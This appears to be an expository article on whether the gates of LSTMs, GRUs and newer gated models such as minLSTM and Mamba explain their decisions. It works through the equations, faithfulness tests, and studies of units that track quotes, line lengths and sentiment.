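# Do the gates of LSTMs and other recurrent networks explain their decisions?

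## Gated recurrent networks and what counts as an explanation

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, such as the words of a sentence or the hourly readings of a river gauge, and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. The best-known design is long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. They scale how much old memory stays, how much new content enters and how much the rest of the network receives. Anyone with access to the network can print these numbers while it runs, but whether they explain a particular decision depends a good deal on what "explain" means.

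### From the plain recurrent network to the LSTM

A plain recurrent network needs only one equation. At step t it combines the current input x_t with the previous hidden state h_(t-1):

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)
```

W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants, and tanh squashes each result into the range from -1 to 1. The network uses the same weights at every step. A final layer turns the hidden state into an output, such as the probability that a film review is positive.

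Training starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the steps, computing how much a small change at each one would have altered that error. This quantity, the gradient, is multiplied at each step by roughly the weight of a connection times the slope of the squashing function. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, analysed the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 0.25. Along any single path, a weight smaller than 4 therefore gives a factor below 1. A weight of 3.6 gives at most 0.9 per step, and 0.9 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.00003, so an error at the end of a hundred-step sequence has almost no influence on how the network learns to treat the beginning. Larger weights generally do not help, because they push the sigmoid towards its flat ends, where the slope shrinks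 faster than the weight grows. Where the factors do exceed 1, the gradient explodes. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed capping the gradient's size to address this.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was a unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing, so that the error passes back through it unchanged. By itself such a unit works badly, because training pulls its weights in conflicting directions. The incoming weight has to let in a useful input at one moment and keep out irrelevant ones afterwards, while the outgoing weight has to both retrieve the stored content and keep it from disturbing other units. An input gate and an output gate resolve these conflicts, and with them the network learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps in artificial tasks. The 1997 design had no forget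 gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, credit it to Felix Gers and colleagues, who wanted the network to reset its own state.

With the forget gate in place, the equations in general use are these:

```
forget gate     f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)
input gate      i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)
output gate     o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)
candidate       g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t-1) + b_g)
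cell state      c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t
hidden state    h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)
```

Here σ is the logistic sigmoid and * multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The cell state c is the internal memory, and the hidden state h is the gated version of c that feeds the output and the next step. A unit is one coordinate of the cell state, with its three gate values.

Suppose a unit holds 2.0, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate 0.5, its candidate -0.4 and its output gate 0.1. The new cell value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (-0.4) = 1.6. The hidden value is 0.1 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.09. The unit keeps most of its large stored value but outputs almost none of it at this step. Along the direct route from one cell state back to the previous one, the gradient is multiplied by the forget gate, so a gate near 1 preserves both the stored value and the gradient.

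The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, merges the two states into one and needs only two gates, an update gate z and a reset gate r:

```
z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_(t-1) + b_z),   r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_(t-1) + b_r)
h_t = (1 - z_t) * h_(t-1) + z_t * tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t * h_(t-1)) + b_h)
```

A GRU's update gate, z_t, sets the shares of old and new content, which always sum to 1, whereas an LSTM unit can keep everything and write everything at the same step. The reset gate sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. Some papers swap the roles of z_t and 1 - z_t, so interpreting a gate value requires knowing the convention. In *The RNN Homunculus* (2026), a value near 1 copies the old state. The same paper derives the learning signal for a GRU's update gate as the gradient at that step times the difference between the old state and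 the candidate. That gradient may still be tiny early in a long sequence, so training may shape the gates only weakly, even though they ease the vanishing gradient for the memory.

Newer models keep gates but change how they work. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, let gates be exponentials, which can exceed 1, and add a normalizing term, so an input gate's size matters only relative to the gates at other steps. The minLSTM of Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, drops the output gate and computes the other two from the current input alone. In its first layer, the same word therefore always produces the same gate values, whatever came before it. *Mamba* (2023) describes a model whose gate is a step size that depends on the input. A large step resets the state and takes in the current input, and a small one preserves the state and ignores the input.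 Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, write xLSTM, Mamba's successor Mamba-2 and a third model, Gated DeltaNet, in terms of input and forget gates, and report that competitive hybrid language models now include Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers. Transformers, which connect the positions of a sequence directly through attention, displaced LSTMs from most language work after 2017, but engineers kept using LSTMs elsewhere. Beck and colleagues name flood warning and the magnetic control of nuclear fusion, *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) covers their use in error correction, and *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) builds on LSTMs and GRUs to model physical systems from measured data.

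### The claim that gates explain

There is a reasonable case for reading gates as explanations. Each gate in an LSTM has a name and a fixed place in the equations, whereas the hidden coordinates of a plain recurrent network have no assigned roles. A gate's value lies between 0 and 1, and the program can log it without extra computation. If a unit's forget gate falls to 0.01, the update removes 99% of the old cell value at that step, which follows from the arithmetic alone. If the input gate stays near 0 while the network processes a word, the unit writes almost nothing from that word. The strongest version of the claim is that gates show what the network remembered and ignored, and that this record explains why it decided as it did.

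The usual vocabulary encourages this reading. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, describe the three gates as controlling whether a memory cell is updated, reset or revealed. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* says the forget gate "decides what information to discard". *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) adds a sentence memory to a Transformer-style model and calls a learned gate on that memory a "direct readout" of how heavily each layer weights it. That gate is one learned number per layer and does not vary with the input, so at most it could describe the model's general behavior, not any single decision.

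Other writers are more cautious. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018) states that the function of gates "has not been fully understood". *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) treats gating mainly as a learned way of keeping the network's dynamics stable enough to preserve information. This is close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original reason for introducing gates, which was to make the network trainable rather than to explain its decisions.

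Showing that a gate matters to a network's performance also doesn't show that it explains the network's decisions. Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs, and found that the forget gate and the output activation function (the tanh around c_t) were the most critical components. Karpathy and colleagues pointed out that such studies measure only the effect on overall test performance. A component can be indispensable on average even if its value at the seventh word of one review does little to explain how the network classified that review.

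### Three meanings of "explain"

The claim that gates make an LSTM interpretable may mean that its parts can be inspected, that a person could follow the whole computation, or that one can say why a particular input gave a particular output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) supplies most of the terms for distinguishing these meanings. It divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily revealing its mechanism.

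Inspection is where gated networks do best. Every internal quantity is available and its place in the equations is known, a property called architectural transparency from here on. It falls short of what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning of its own. A forget gate of 0.97 on unit 212 has a clear arithmetical meaning: the unit kept 97% of its value. What that value stood for is another matter, and nothing in the equations settles it. Lipton also warns that parts which look readable can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. (His third kind of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure and whether it provably converges. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*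 (2026), which still works with his three categories, uses the same label for an open path from input to output, so the term needs care.)

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can follow its computation, taking the input and the parameters and stepping through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. This depends more on a model's size than on its type, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. An LSTM with two or three units might be simulatable. One of the networks that Karpathy and colleagues trained to predict the next character of a text had a single layer of 512 units and about 1.3 million parameters. It produces 1,536 gate values per character, or more than 150,000 over a hundred characters, and each prediction takes around a million multiplications, so nobody could follow the computation by reading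 it, even though all of it is visible.

A patient, a loan applicant or an engineer tracing a fault usually wants to know the reason for a particular decision. Suppose an LSTM classifies "not a good film" as negative, with high input gates at "not" and high forget gates afterwards. This shows that some units stored something at "not" and kept it, but not whether what they stored was the negation or whether the output depended on it.

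### Faithful and plausible explanations

In standard terms, the gap in the film example is between plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, organize their assessment of explanation methods for language models around the same two criteria.

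Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." A model whose design seems to explain itself has to pass the same tests as an explanation produced afterwards. Their example is attention, the weights by which many language models combine information from different words. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness. The argument also applies to gates, which, like attention weights, are internal multipliers with a suggestive name.

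They also rule out asking people whether an explanation looks right, since that measures plausibility. An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

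Tests of faithfulness need assumptions of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every method that scores inputs separately assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. In a gated network, that independence is doubtful because the gate that scales one word's contribution depends on other words. This is one reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg's further advice and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how far an explanation can be trusted, for which task and which kind of input. They left open how to measure that degree, and an experimenter who reports a score has to say what it measures.

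Four kinds of evidence recur in research on gated networks. An attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one decision. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, from a network's internal states. An ablation sets one or more units to zero or another fixed value to see how the output changes. A deletion test removes the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and measures how much the output changes.

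Lipton, writing about proposals for a legal right to explanation, argued that a useful explanation must rest on falsifiable propositions and give people a way to contest them. A similar standard can be applied to gates. An explanation of a decision must identify what would have changed that decision, and it must survive a test that could have refuted it. "The forget gates stayed high after 'not'" fails as it stands, because no change to the output would contradict it. A short experiment could refute a more specific claim, such as "The output was negative because these twenty units carried the negation to the end, and clearing them after 'not' would have made it positive."

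## What the LSTM equations say about a decision

The old cell value in an LSTM's update equation is itself the result of that equation one step earlier, so one can substitute the equation into itself, step after step, back to a cell that starts at zero. This gives the cell value as a sum over all the tokens read so far:

```
c_t = sum over j = 1 ... t of  (f_(j+1) * f_(j+2) * ... * f_t) * i_j * g_j
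```

Each term belongs to one token. At step j the unit wrote i_j * g_j, and every forget gate since then has scaled that amount. The latest token has no later forget gates, so its term counts in full. Take one unit that reads three tokens:

| Token | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Amount written | Share left at step 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.27 |
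| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | -0.5 | -0.05 | 0.5 | -0.025 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | -0.4 | -0.36 | 1 | -0.36 |

The contributions add up to -0.115. Running the update step by step gives the same number, by way of 0.6 and 0.49.

This sum is the best formal case for reading gates as explanations. The contributions add up exactly to the cell value, and a program can log every number involved. The sum also captures how forget gates compound over time, which reading gates one at a time misses. A forget gate of 0.95 keeps 95% of the stored value at one step, but fifty such steps in a row leave less than 8%.

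### How much of the work the gates do

However, a candidate depends on the previous hidden state as well as the current token, so the term for "film" may include content that arrived with "not". Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, treat the candidate equation as a plain recurrent network inside the LSTM, and the gates as a mechanism that computes a weighted sum of its outputs. To find out which part matters, they removed the inner recurrent network, making the candidate a linear function of the current token alone, but kept the gates dependent on the hidden state. Other versions also dropped the output gate, made the gates independent of the hidden state, or had no gates at all. They tested each version in existing systems for four language tasks, using the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the full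 LSTM, which if anything favored the full LSTM.

| Version | Next-word prediction (perplexity, lower is better) | Question answering (F1) | Parsing (% of words attached correctly) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 78.8 | 78.2 | 90.60 | 38.19 |
| Candidate reads only the current token | 76.0 | 77.2 | 90.77 | 37.84 |
| The same, without the output gate | 78.5 | 77.9 | 90.70 | 38.36 |
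| Candidate and gates read only the current token | 82.9 | 77.2 | 90.53 | 36.98 |
| No gates (plain recurrent network) | 126.1 | 66.5 | 87.75 | 26.52 |

Removing the gates raised perplexity by more than half and lowered the translation score by almost 12 points. Removing the inner recurrent network barely changed performance, and it improved the language model. Levy and colleagues conclude that the weighted sum, rather than the inner network, accounts for most of the LSTM's success on language.

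In the simplified network, each term does combine one token's own content with a weight, which makes the sum more attractive as an explanation. But the change also moves the memory's sensitivity to context into the gates. If the network stores something different for "good" after "not", the difference can only come from a gate, and the sum doesn't explain the gate values. The experiment is also indirect evidence about ordinary LSTMs. Levy and colleagues trained each version from scratch, so they showed that a network without the inner recurrence can do about as well, but not how much a standard LSTM relies on that recurrence.

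They call the weighted sum a "cousin" of the self-attention in transformers and draw its weights as heat maps in the same way. In a language model, common function words faded quickly, while rare words that signal the topic kept their weight over long distances. In a parser, function words useful for syntax lasted longer. The maps are coarse because an LSTM has a separate weight for every unit, and each square shows only the length of the vector of those weights. Unlike attention weights, these weights can only shrink as later tokens arrive and need not add up to 1.

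Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, had already used the sum to score words. They took each word's term at the end of a review, passed it through the output gate and the output weights, and looked for phrases that consistently favored one class. A simple classifier then labeled each new review by the highest-ranked phrase it contained. On Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, the classifier was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. Its accuracy fell to 81.2% with scores that ignored the later forget gates, and to 65.0% with scores based on gradients. On single sentences from film reviews, including the forget gates did not help. The classifier reached 76.2% with them and 77.4% without.

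The forget gates therefore carry useful information about long texts, at least on average. However, these accuracies measure how well the phrases predict the correct labels, not whether the LSTM relied on those phrases in a given review. The LSTM correctly classified a sentence calling a film a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess" as positive, whereas the phrase classifier matched "mess" and chose negative. Averaging each phrase over all its occurrences causes some of the phrase classifier's errors, but Murdoch and Szlam also concluded that the LSTM had learned relationships that their phrases missed.

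### Tokens that act through later gates

The contributions describe the run that took place, but an explanation of a decision also has to cover what would have happened otherwise, for instance if token 1 had been missing. Suppose deleting token 1 in the example also lowers the input gate at step 3 from 0.9 to 0.2, while everything else stays fixed. Token 1's term disappears, and token 3's term shrinks from -0.36 to 0.2 × (-0.4) = -0.08. Adding token 2's term of -0.025 gives a total of -0.105.

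The presence of token 1 therefore changed the cell value by -0.01, although its term in the sum is +0.27, because it also opened the input gate at step 3 and let in a further -0.28. This can happen in a standard LSTM because the previous hidden state feeds every gate. If the output gate at step 2 was fully open, a recurrent weight of about 7 from this unit to its own input gate could produce this effect, as could smaller weights from several units that respond to token 1.

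Calculus gives the general form. For a single unit, the effect of a small change in the old cell value on the new one is:

```
dc_t/dc_(t-1) = f_t  +  c_(t-1) · df_t/dc_(t-1)  +  g_t · di_t/dc_(t-1)  +  i_t · dg_t/dc_(t-1)
```

The unrolled sum contains only the first term, f_t, and omits the terms for the routes through the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. The two gate terms almost vanish when the gates are saturated, because a saturated gate barely responds to small changes. But deleting a word is a larger change, and it can push a gate from one end of its range to the other.

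This happens in a one-unit LSTM that Merrill, Weiss and colleagues constructed for a proof in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020). It reads a string of a's followed by b's and counts the a's minus the b's, without going below zero. The forget and output gates are always 1. The candidate is +1 for an "a" and -1 for a "b", and the input gate is 1 unless the token is a "b" and the count is already zero. On "aabbb" the contributions are +1, +1, -1, -1 and 0, and the final count is 0. Without the first "a", they are +1, -1, 0 and 0, and the final count is still 0. The first "a" contributed +1 but didn't change the final count, because without it the input gate closes one step earlier. The forget gates don't show this difference, since they are 1 in both runs.

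A token's term also leaves out what the token erases. Without token 3, the cell in the three-token example would stay at 0.49, so token 3 changed it by -0.605. Its own term is only -0.36. The remaining -0.245 is the half of the old value that its forget gate removed, and this loss appears in the sum as smaller terms for tokens 1 and 2. In a review where "but" erases what came before, the term for "but" could be close to zero.

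Research on transformers has the same gap. The Transformer Circuits Thread uses attribution graphs to trace how one internal feature affects another. These graphs freeze the attention patterns so that contributions can be summed, which the Thread acknowledges means "ignoring why they have those attention patterns". The unrolled sum freezes gates in the same way. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced contextual decomposition, which instead splits each cell and hidden value into the part that comes from a phrase alone and the part that involves other words.

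### What the terms do not settle

Even where no later gate reacts, a contribution of +0.27 is hard to interpret without knowing what the unit represents. A unit may respond to several properties of the text, or share a property with many other units.

The sum also gives only the cell's value, while the decision depends on the output layer. A unit adds w * o_t * tanh(c_t) to the score of a class, where w is the unit's output weight for that class. With the output gate fully open, the cell value of -0.115 lowers the score by about 0.34 if the weight is 3 and raises it by the same amount if the weight is -3. If the output gate is near 0, the unit hardly affects the score.

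The sign of a contribution is arbitrary on its own. If we reverse the sign of the weights and the constant that produce any unit's candidate, then reverse all the weights applied to its hidden value, the network's outputs and gates stay exactly the same, but every contribution to that unit's cell changes sign.

The tanh between the cell and the output makes credit harder to assign because it flattens large values. Suppose three tokens each contribute 0.9 to a cell. Murdoch and Szlam's method adds the terms in reading order and credits each token with the resulting rise in tanh, so they receive about 0.72, 0.23 and 0.04. Adding them in the opposite order would reverse the credits, and the equations don't justify preferring either order.

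An input gate's value alone does not determine how much an LSTM writes to its cell state, because the gate is multiplied by a candidate value. With a gate of 0.95 and a candidate of 0, the LSTM writes nothing. If one token has a gate of 0.8 and a candidate of 0.25, and another has a gate of 0.4 and a candidate of 0.5, the LSTM writes 0.2 for both. Someone comparing only the gates would conclude that the first token counted twice as much.

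An LSTM can retain information even when its forget gate is 0, because the candidate is computed partly from the previous hidden state and can write the old content back at every step. Hand-built networks with opposite forget gates can therefore give the same answers. In the simplified LSTM of Levy and colleagues, the candidate can't restore old content this way because it depends only on the current token.

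### Gates as the output of a recurrent network

The remaining question is why each gate took the value it did. *The RNN Homunculus* addresses this question, though for a different purpose. A homunculus is a little person whom a faulty theory of the mind places inside the head to do the seeing, which leaves the little person's own seeing unexplained. The paper finds a similar gap in the usual account, in which gates let LSTMs and GRUs learn long-range dependencies by preserving information and gradients. A recurrent network, which the paper calls the gate-RNN, must learn to set those gates, and it faces the same vanishing gradients as any other recurrent network.

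The paper tests this with a task based on XOR, the logical operation that is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Each sequence contains two informative tokens, both drawn either from 0 and 1 or from 2 and 3, and the rest is random filler. The network has to classify sequences by which pair the tokens came from and whether they are equal, which makes four classes. The informative tokens are at the two ends of the sequence in the hard examples and within the last ten positions in the easy ones.

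When every training example was hard, the accuracy of GRUs and LSTMs on long sequences fell to about 50%. A network can reach that score by recognizing the pair from the last token and guessing whether the first one matched. When a fifth of the training examples were easy, mean accuracy was about 90% or higher at all tested lengths, although every test example was hard. A plain recurrent network stayed near 50% on long sequences even with easy examples and more than twice as many units. When only the pair 2 and 3 had easy examples, accuracy on the other pair also rose, to roughly 70–85% on longer sequences. This suggests that the networks had learned a way of retaining memory through filler that partly generalized across pairs.

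The architecture was the same in both conditions, so having gates does not guarantee that they do what their names suggest. In one failed GRU run, average gate values did not clearly differ between informative and filler tokens. In a successful run they differed, and filler tokens left more of the old state in place. These are single runs, and the paper notes that it did not isolate the gates' causal role.

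The average forget gate alone does not show whether an LSTM's memory stayed the same, because the input gate and the candidate also change the cell, and the output gate changes the hidden state. A unit with a forget gate of 1, an input gate of 1 and a candidate of 0.5 keeps its whole old value and still changes by 0.5. In a successful LSTM run, the average forget gate rose on filler tokens, which suggests that the network was preserving its memory. The paper therefore also measured how far the hidden state moved at each token, and found that it moved less on filler than on informative tokens.

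The paper's argument concerns learning, so extending it to explanation is an inference, but the equations support it. Explaining the input gate at step 3 requires the hidden state at step 2, which depends on the output gate and the cell at step 2. These depend on gates and candidates that take the hidden state at step 1 as input. The chain ends at the first token, but by then the explanation includes every connected unit at every step, so a person would have to follow nearly the whole computation.

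### Gates that read only the current input

Much of this difficulty disappears if the gates and the candidate don't depend on the hidden state, as in the minLSTM. Every term in the equation for dc_t/dc_(t-1) except f_t is then zero. In a single minLSTM layer, deleting token 1 from the worked example would leave the later gates unchanged, so the cell would change by exactly the token's contribution of 0.27. The token "not" would also fully explain why its gate was at 0.9.

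For tasks where the scale of the state should not grow with time, Feng and colleagues recommend a version of minLSTM that divides the forget and input gates by their sum. In this version, a forget gate of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the layer keeps 90% of the old value. If the input gate is also 0.9, the layer keeps half.

Tokens can also interact when the gates depend only on the input, because each token's forget gate scales what earlier tokens contributed. For example, two units can solve the XOR task if 0 and 1 are the only informative tokens. One unit switches to 1 whenever it reads a 1, the other switches to 1 whenever it reads a 0, and both otherwise keep their value. At the end the two values add up to 2 if the informative tokens differ and to 1 if they match. In this case the gates, candidates and output weights together explain the decision. In *The RNN Homunculus*, single-layer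 minLSTMs with 20 units learned this version of the task perfectly in every run when 40% of the training examples were easy. With only hard examples, they approached chance as the sequences grew longer, so gates can still be hard to learn even when they don't depend on the hidden state.

Mamba offers a similar simplification. Its paper proves that, in a special case with one state value per channel, the step size acts as a selective gate, like a GRU's update gate but computed from the current input alone. The gate sets the current input's share of the new state, and the old state makes up the rest.

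The full model differs from this in ways that affect interpretation. The input also controls how content enters the state and how the layer reads it out, so the step size doesn't fully describe how the layer handles the input. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) describes the architecture, in which a short convolution first mixes each token with its neighbors, so the "current input" combines several tokens. A gate value at "good" may therefore already reflect a "not" just before it.

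Ali and colleagues unroll the Mamba layer into the same kind of sum and arrange the weights for each channel in a matrix, with one row for each output position and one column for each input position. Each matrix resembles a transformer's attention matrix, but Mamba has far more of them. A small Mamba vision model has 384 channels per layer, where a comparable transformer has 3 attention heads, and each channel's matrix is a sum over several state values. To obtain one explanation, they average the matrices over all channels in a layer and multiply the results across layers. Averaging makes the explanation readable, but positive and negative weights in different channels can cancel, and a channel that doesn't affect the output counts as much as one that does.

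Multiplying across layers is necessary because practical models stack them, but stacking removes much of the advantage of input-only gates. The second layer's input at each position is the first layer's output, which summarizes everything read so far. From the second layer on, gates therefore depend on history again, as Feng and colleagues point out. They measured the effect of stacking on Selective Copying, a task in which the model must reproduce the relevant tokens of a sequence and ignore filler at unpredictable positions. Single-layer models, whose gates are easiest to explain, performed worst. A minLSTM reached 37.6% with one layer, 85.7% with two and 96.0% with three, while the corresponding GRU, minGRU, reached 37.0%, 96.8% and 99.5%.

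Theory supports the view that input-only gates limit what a network can compute. Merrill and colleagues used their counting LSTM to prove that no unrolled sum can compute that count if its multipliers and written values depend only on the individual tokens. They also studied the quasi-recurrent network, whose gates read a fixed window of recent tokens. If those gates are always fully open or closed, a single layer cannot recognize strings that begin with some number of a's followed by equally many b's and then continue in any way, however powerful the classifier on top. An LSTM can, because its gates can react when the count returns to zero and keep a record of it. Trained networks behaved as predicted on strings of 64 characters. The LSTM and a two-layer quasi-recurrent network solved the task, while a one-layer quasi-recurrent network did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

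Stacking layers did not solve the problem in tests by Hartl and colleagues, who trained current architectures on sequences of 128 tokens and tested them on up to 2,048. Three tasks required the model to track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Mamba-2 failed these tasks, as did the version of xLSTM whose gates depend only on the current input. When half of the xLSTM layers had gates that also depend on the previous hidden state, the model solved all three at every length. Gated DeltaNet could learn the odd-even task at the training length if its forget gate ranged from -1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, but its accuracy fell to 47% at 2,048 tokens. The wider range also changes what the gate means. At -1, the gate keeps the full size of the stored value but reverses its sign, so the gate's setting no longer measures only how much memory remains.

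## Gate and cell values observed in trained networks

The LSTM equations determine what a gate does to a stored value, but not which gate values training produces or what a unit's memory ends up representing. To find out, researchers have run trained networks on real data and recorded their internal values. They have mostly recorded cell states, because a cell value that jumps at an opening quotation mark and drops at the closing one is easy to recognize, whereas describing the same event in the gates takes three numbers per step. Most of the evidence is therefore about what the memory holds rather than about the gates.

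### Units that follow quotes and line lengths

Karpathy and colleagues trained their next-character networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain prose, and on the source code of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters. They colored passages by the value of tanh(c) for a single unit to show where it is strongly positive or strongly negative. One unit starts each line at a high value and declines with every character until the line break, so it works as a line-length counter. Others switch on inside quotation marks, inside comments and strings, or inside the parentheses after an "if". Another grows stronger as the indentation of the code deepens.

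The quote unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though gradients reached back at most 100 characters during training. No error signal had therefore linked a closing quotation mark to an opening one more than 100 characters earlier. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units develop on shorter stretches of text and then generalize to longer ones.

The predictions also indicate that the networks carry information over long distances. The best recurrent networks beat a statistical model that used only the previous 20 characters, and LSTMs had a particular advantage on special characters whose prediction depends on distant text. These results are about whole networks, so they don't show that the network uses the quote unit to predict a closing quotation mark. Other units could carry the same information.

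A unit's name is a guess based on the passages someone looked at. Quoted speech in a novel differs from narration in many ways, such as its use of "I" and "you", and a unit that tracked one of those differences could look much the same in a colored passage as one that tracked the quotation itself. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, reports that researchers identified a "horse racing" unit, then tested it on newly generated contexts and found that it responded to racing in general. The survey also says that Karpathy and colleagues found units that track a word's position in the sentence, but the original paper describes a count that restarts at each line break.

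### How often gates are open or closed

Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate's value was below 0.1, which they called left-saturated, or above 0.9, which they called right-saturated. Many forget gates were often above 0.9, and a few almost always were, so their cells accumulated what they received and lost little of it. No forget gate stayed below 0.1 throughout, so no unit consistently discarded its past. No output gate was permanently open or shut.

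In the second and third layers, gates spent much of their time near 0 or 1, while in the first layer they mostly took values in between. This pattern appeared in all the models, and Karpathy and colleagues write that they "struggle to explain this finding". In the first layer of a GRU, reset gates almost never exceeded 0.9 and update gates rarely fell below 0.1. In the paper's convention, a low update gate preserves the old state, so these units seldom kept their state intact. Karpathy and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer mostly passes its input forward and barely uses the previous hidden state.

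The unrolled sum omits the effect of earlier tokens on later gates. This omission is safer for small changes when the gates are saturated, so the first-layer result means that, in these networks, it is least safe in the layer that reads the characters.

The 0.9 threshold is too coarse to show how long a unit retains a value. Forget gates that stay at 0.9 and 0.999 both count as right-saturated, but after a hundred characters the first leaves almost nothing of a stored value, while the second leaves 90%. A cell would need a forget gate of about 0.997 to retain half of its value over the 230-character quotation without any rewriting. The statistics also summarize each gate's values over a whole text, so they can't explain any single prediction.

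### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, measured one unit over a whole test set rather than only on selected passages. Their network was a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units, a variant in which the current input also alters the recurrent weights. They trained it for about a month to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's final cell states for labeled reviews, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The researchers write in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* that the classifier used "surprisingly few of the learned units", which led them to a single unit that was highly predictive of sentiment.

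With one cut-off value, this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. A unit unrelated to sentiment couldn't plausibly reach 92% on a large test set by chance, even if it was the best of thousands. Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested that conclusion with the published weights. They trained new classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone.

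| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered performance by less than one percentage point on three datasets and slightly improved it on the fourth. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. On the Stanford data, most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment unit alone. The network therefore stores a good deal of information about sentiment in other units, and the sentiment unit is a convenient summary of it.

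The sentiment unit may still explain many of the original classifier's decisions well, because it had a conspicuously large weight in that classifier, which was trained on all units. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after each removal, so training could find new weights for the remaining units. Their result therefore shows that another classifier could work without the sentiment unit, but not that the original classifier did not use it.

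They also added one word to the end of each test review. Adding "Wonderful" reduced accuracy on the Stanford data from 91.76% to 52.17%. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and a single word hardly affected accuracy on them, but ten positive words reduced it to 50.30%. These classifiers used the final values of all the units. When the classifier instead used each unit's average over the whole review, the added words barely changed accuracy. Radford and colleagues had described the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, and they suspected that the network focused on the last few sentences of long documents. A final cell value can therefore predict the sentiment of ordinary reviews very well but still depend too heavily on how a review ends.

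To respond so strongly to the last few words, the cells must either admit new content quickly or discard old content. Both studies examined cell values, so they don't show whether the input gates or the forget gates were responsible.

Radford and colleagues showed that the unit affects the network's output. When they fixed its value at 1 or -1 throughout, the network generated mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns the text the network generates, while the accuracy figures measure a separate classifier.

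### Snow and soil moisture in river models

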